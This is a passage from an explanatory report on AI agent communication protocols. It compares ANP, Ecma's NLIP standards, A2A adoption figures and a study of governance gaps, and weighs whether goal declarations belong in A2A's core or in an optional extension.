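The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has a similar step, which its designers call a meta-protocol. Two agents first negotiate a format and then work in it. Yuan and colleagues add that ANP's agent descriptions list callable actions with their inputs and outputs in JSON-LD, a data format in which a field name can link to a published definition. If `arriveBy` linked to a definition that specified landing time, the assistant could discover the difference before sending its request. But agreeing on a format does not resolve an ambiguity in what the employee said, which may be why ANP scores poorly for clarification in the survey.

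### The Natural Language Interaction Protocol

Ecma International, a standards organisation in Geneva, has published standards for agents that communicate in ordinary language. According to ServiceNow AI Research's *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)* (2025), Ecma approved the documents on 10 December 2025. They cover messages between two agents and between a person and an agent:

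| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ECMA-430 | The core message format |
| ECMA-431, 432 and 433 | Sending the messages over HTTP, WebSocket and AMQP, three existing ways to transport data |
| ECMA-434 | Security requirements |
| TR/113 | An explanatory guide with use cases and sample exchanges |

Ecma International calls the result a "universal envelope protocol". The envelope can hold text, structured data and files, and is meant to replace interfaces that programmers have to write for each service. It makes messages easier to deliver and parse, but it does not define what "same cabin" means, so the receiving agent's model still has to interpret the contents. The sample exchanges in Ecma International's *Explanatory guide to the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) could show developers how to phrase a request, but the guide is informative only, and the standards take precedence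 wherever the two conflict.

### How widely developers use A2A

Any shared vocabulary for goals becomes more valuable as more agents can exchange messages. Three figures for A2A's adoption seem to contradict one another:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 (April 2026) | Organisations that support the standard, according to the A2A project | Whether each one runs any A2A agents |
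| 310 (November 2026) | Valid agent cards on the open web | Agents on private networks or in catalogues |
| 5 of 22 (November 2026) | AI firms that "use" A2A | Which firms these are and what counts as use |

The Linux Foundation announced the first figure, up from just over 50 a year earlier. A supporter may run thousands of agents, sell software that includes A2A, or only endorse the standard. For the second, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted agent cards, and one company can publish dozens of them or none. The third figure comes from an image caption in Rijo's guide to A2A. The caption doesn't name the 22 firms or define "use", so the figure can't support a claim that 23% of the industry has adopted the protocol.

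All three figures can be correct because they count different things. The Axios article on A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation also reports that the foundation has more than 250 members. That figure is easy to confuse with the other three, but the foundation hosts several projects, and members don't have to use A2A.

None of these counts measures how many jobs pass between agents from different developers, so named deployments are more informative. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei's assistant Celia uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with it. A user can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call. These examples cross company boundaries, but a request to call someone leaves much less to interpret than a request to rebook a trip.

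### The study of governance gaps

Kang and Diponegoro examined what agents can express over five protocols when making a group decision. They checked each protocol for six things: rules for membership, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, referral to a person, and an audit trail for reconstructing the decision. Each protocol received two points for fully supporting a requirement and one for partially supporting it, for a maximum of 12.

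| Protocol | Requirements with partial support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Membership, debate | 2 |
| ANP | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully supports any of the six requirements. The study's summary lists voting and minority views as absent from every protocol, and its detailed findings add referral to a person. Referral counts as absent only under a strict definition. A2A lets a remote agent pause until a person approves a destructive step, but Kang and Diponegoro require stated conditions for referring a group's decision to a human authority.

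Some of the study's background is wrong. It describes IBM's ACP as a descendant of FIPA's language, with message types such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter". IBM's published interface has messages made up of content parts, and runs that track the work, but none of these message types. The confusion may come from the name, since Yuan and colleagues list three different protocols called ACP. If ACP has no negotiation messages, it loses its point for debate and its score falls to 1. The study also treats ACP as a separate protocol in mid-2026, although it had merged into A2A in August 2025.

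The study gives 2026 as the year Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, but the donation took place on 23 June 2025. A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation cannot explain the error, because the move came two months after the June 2026 specifications that the study assesses. The wrong date does not affect A2A's score or the finding about voting, which depend on what the specifications contain.

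The six requirements concern group decisions, so a protocol could score 12 and still have no agreed meaning for "arrive by 12:30". The study observes that a protocol can carry a vote inside an ordinary message, but other agents cannot validate or enforce the vote if the protocol does not define it. The same applies to a deadline. Kang and Diponegoro also note that A2A's extension mechanism would allow developers to add governance features, but that nobody had proposed any.

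### Who could standardise goal declarations

The Agentic AI Foundation is in the best position to write a single definition of a goal for A2A and MCP, because it hosts both. Its programme on business processes that involve several agents covers ["handoff protocols, role definitions, and state guarantees"](Agentic AI Foundation).

The Linux Foundation's roadmap for A2A, published before the move, included an interoperability specification, more testing tools and joint work on registries. Handoffs and interoperability tests are natural places to define an outcome, though neither plan mentions goals. The foundation's members include many of the companies whose agents would have to disclose their incentives.

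The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the standards behind much of the web, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, and several people have submitted drafts on agent communication, but a draft carries no endorsement. A specification can become a full Internet Standard only after at least two independent implementations have worked together, a rule that would suit goal declarations well. For a goal format, the test should check whether both implementations accept the same bookings, as well as whether they can read each other's messages.

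The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards for JSON-LD and decentralised identifiers, both of which ANP uses. It also hosts a community group on AI agent protocols, but the group's reports are not official W3C standards. W3C's experience with linked definitions would help in building a shared vocabulary, although the semantic web shows that companies may not adopt one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 on security, identity and interoperability. NIST usually supports industry-developed standards, so it is more likely to contribute tests and guidance than a message field. Ecma could also add a goal format to NLIP, whose core standard already has a place for structured data.

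Airlines and travel companies would have to define travel terms such as "same cabin", because no general standards body is well placed to do so. A general standard could specify where agents state a goal, how the goal refers to a vocabulary, and what an agent must do if it does not recognise a term.

### A required core field or an optional extension

A required field for the outcome in A2A's core would apply to every agent. Clients could no longer omit the outcome by accident, and developers of remote agents would know where to look for it. A core field would also avoid mismatched extension versions.

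Requiring the field would add work to every job, including those that do not need a declared outcome. A client that wants a file converted would have to write "The file is in the new format", which adds nothing to the request. Developers would probably fill the field automatically with a copy of the user's message, and a remote agent could not tell such copies from carefully written outcomes. A required field would also make existing requests invalid under the new version. Agents using A2A would detect the mismatch, because a client states its version and a remote agent that does not support it returns an error, but many agents would be unable to work together until their developers updated them.

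An optional extension lets the developers who need it start now. Travel developers could use one to define landing times and fare conditions without needing payroll companies to agree. If the design is bad, few agents will depend on it. The MCP project's decision to move tasks into an extension supports this cautious approach.

The drawbacks are that a remote agent may ignore an optional extension, and that rival extensions can divide an industry, as AdCP and AAMP have divided advertising. The first problem is easier to solve. A2A could follow AP2's rule for unknown constraints and let clients mark a goal or constraint so that a remote agent must reject the task if it doesn't understand it.

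A standard can make a requirement mandatory in some cases without imposing it on everyone. Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) keeps the security requirements in a separate document but makes them mandatory for anyone who claims to conform to NLIP. A goal format could likewise stay separate from A2A's core but be mandatory for certain kinds of work, such as jobs that spend a principal's money.

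An extension is a better starting point than a required field, because nobody has yet shown that agents from different developers would interpret a goal field the same way. Even if every client had to declare an outcome, the travel agent could still take "arrive by 12:30" to mean the landing time.
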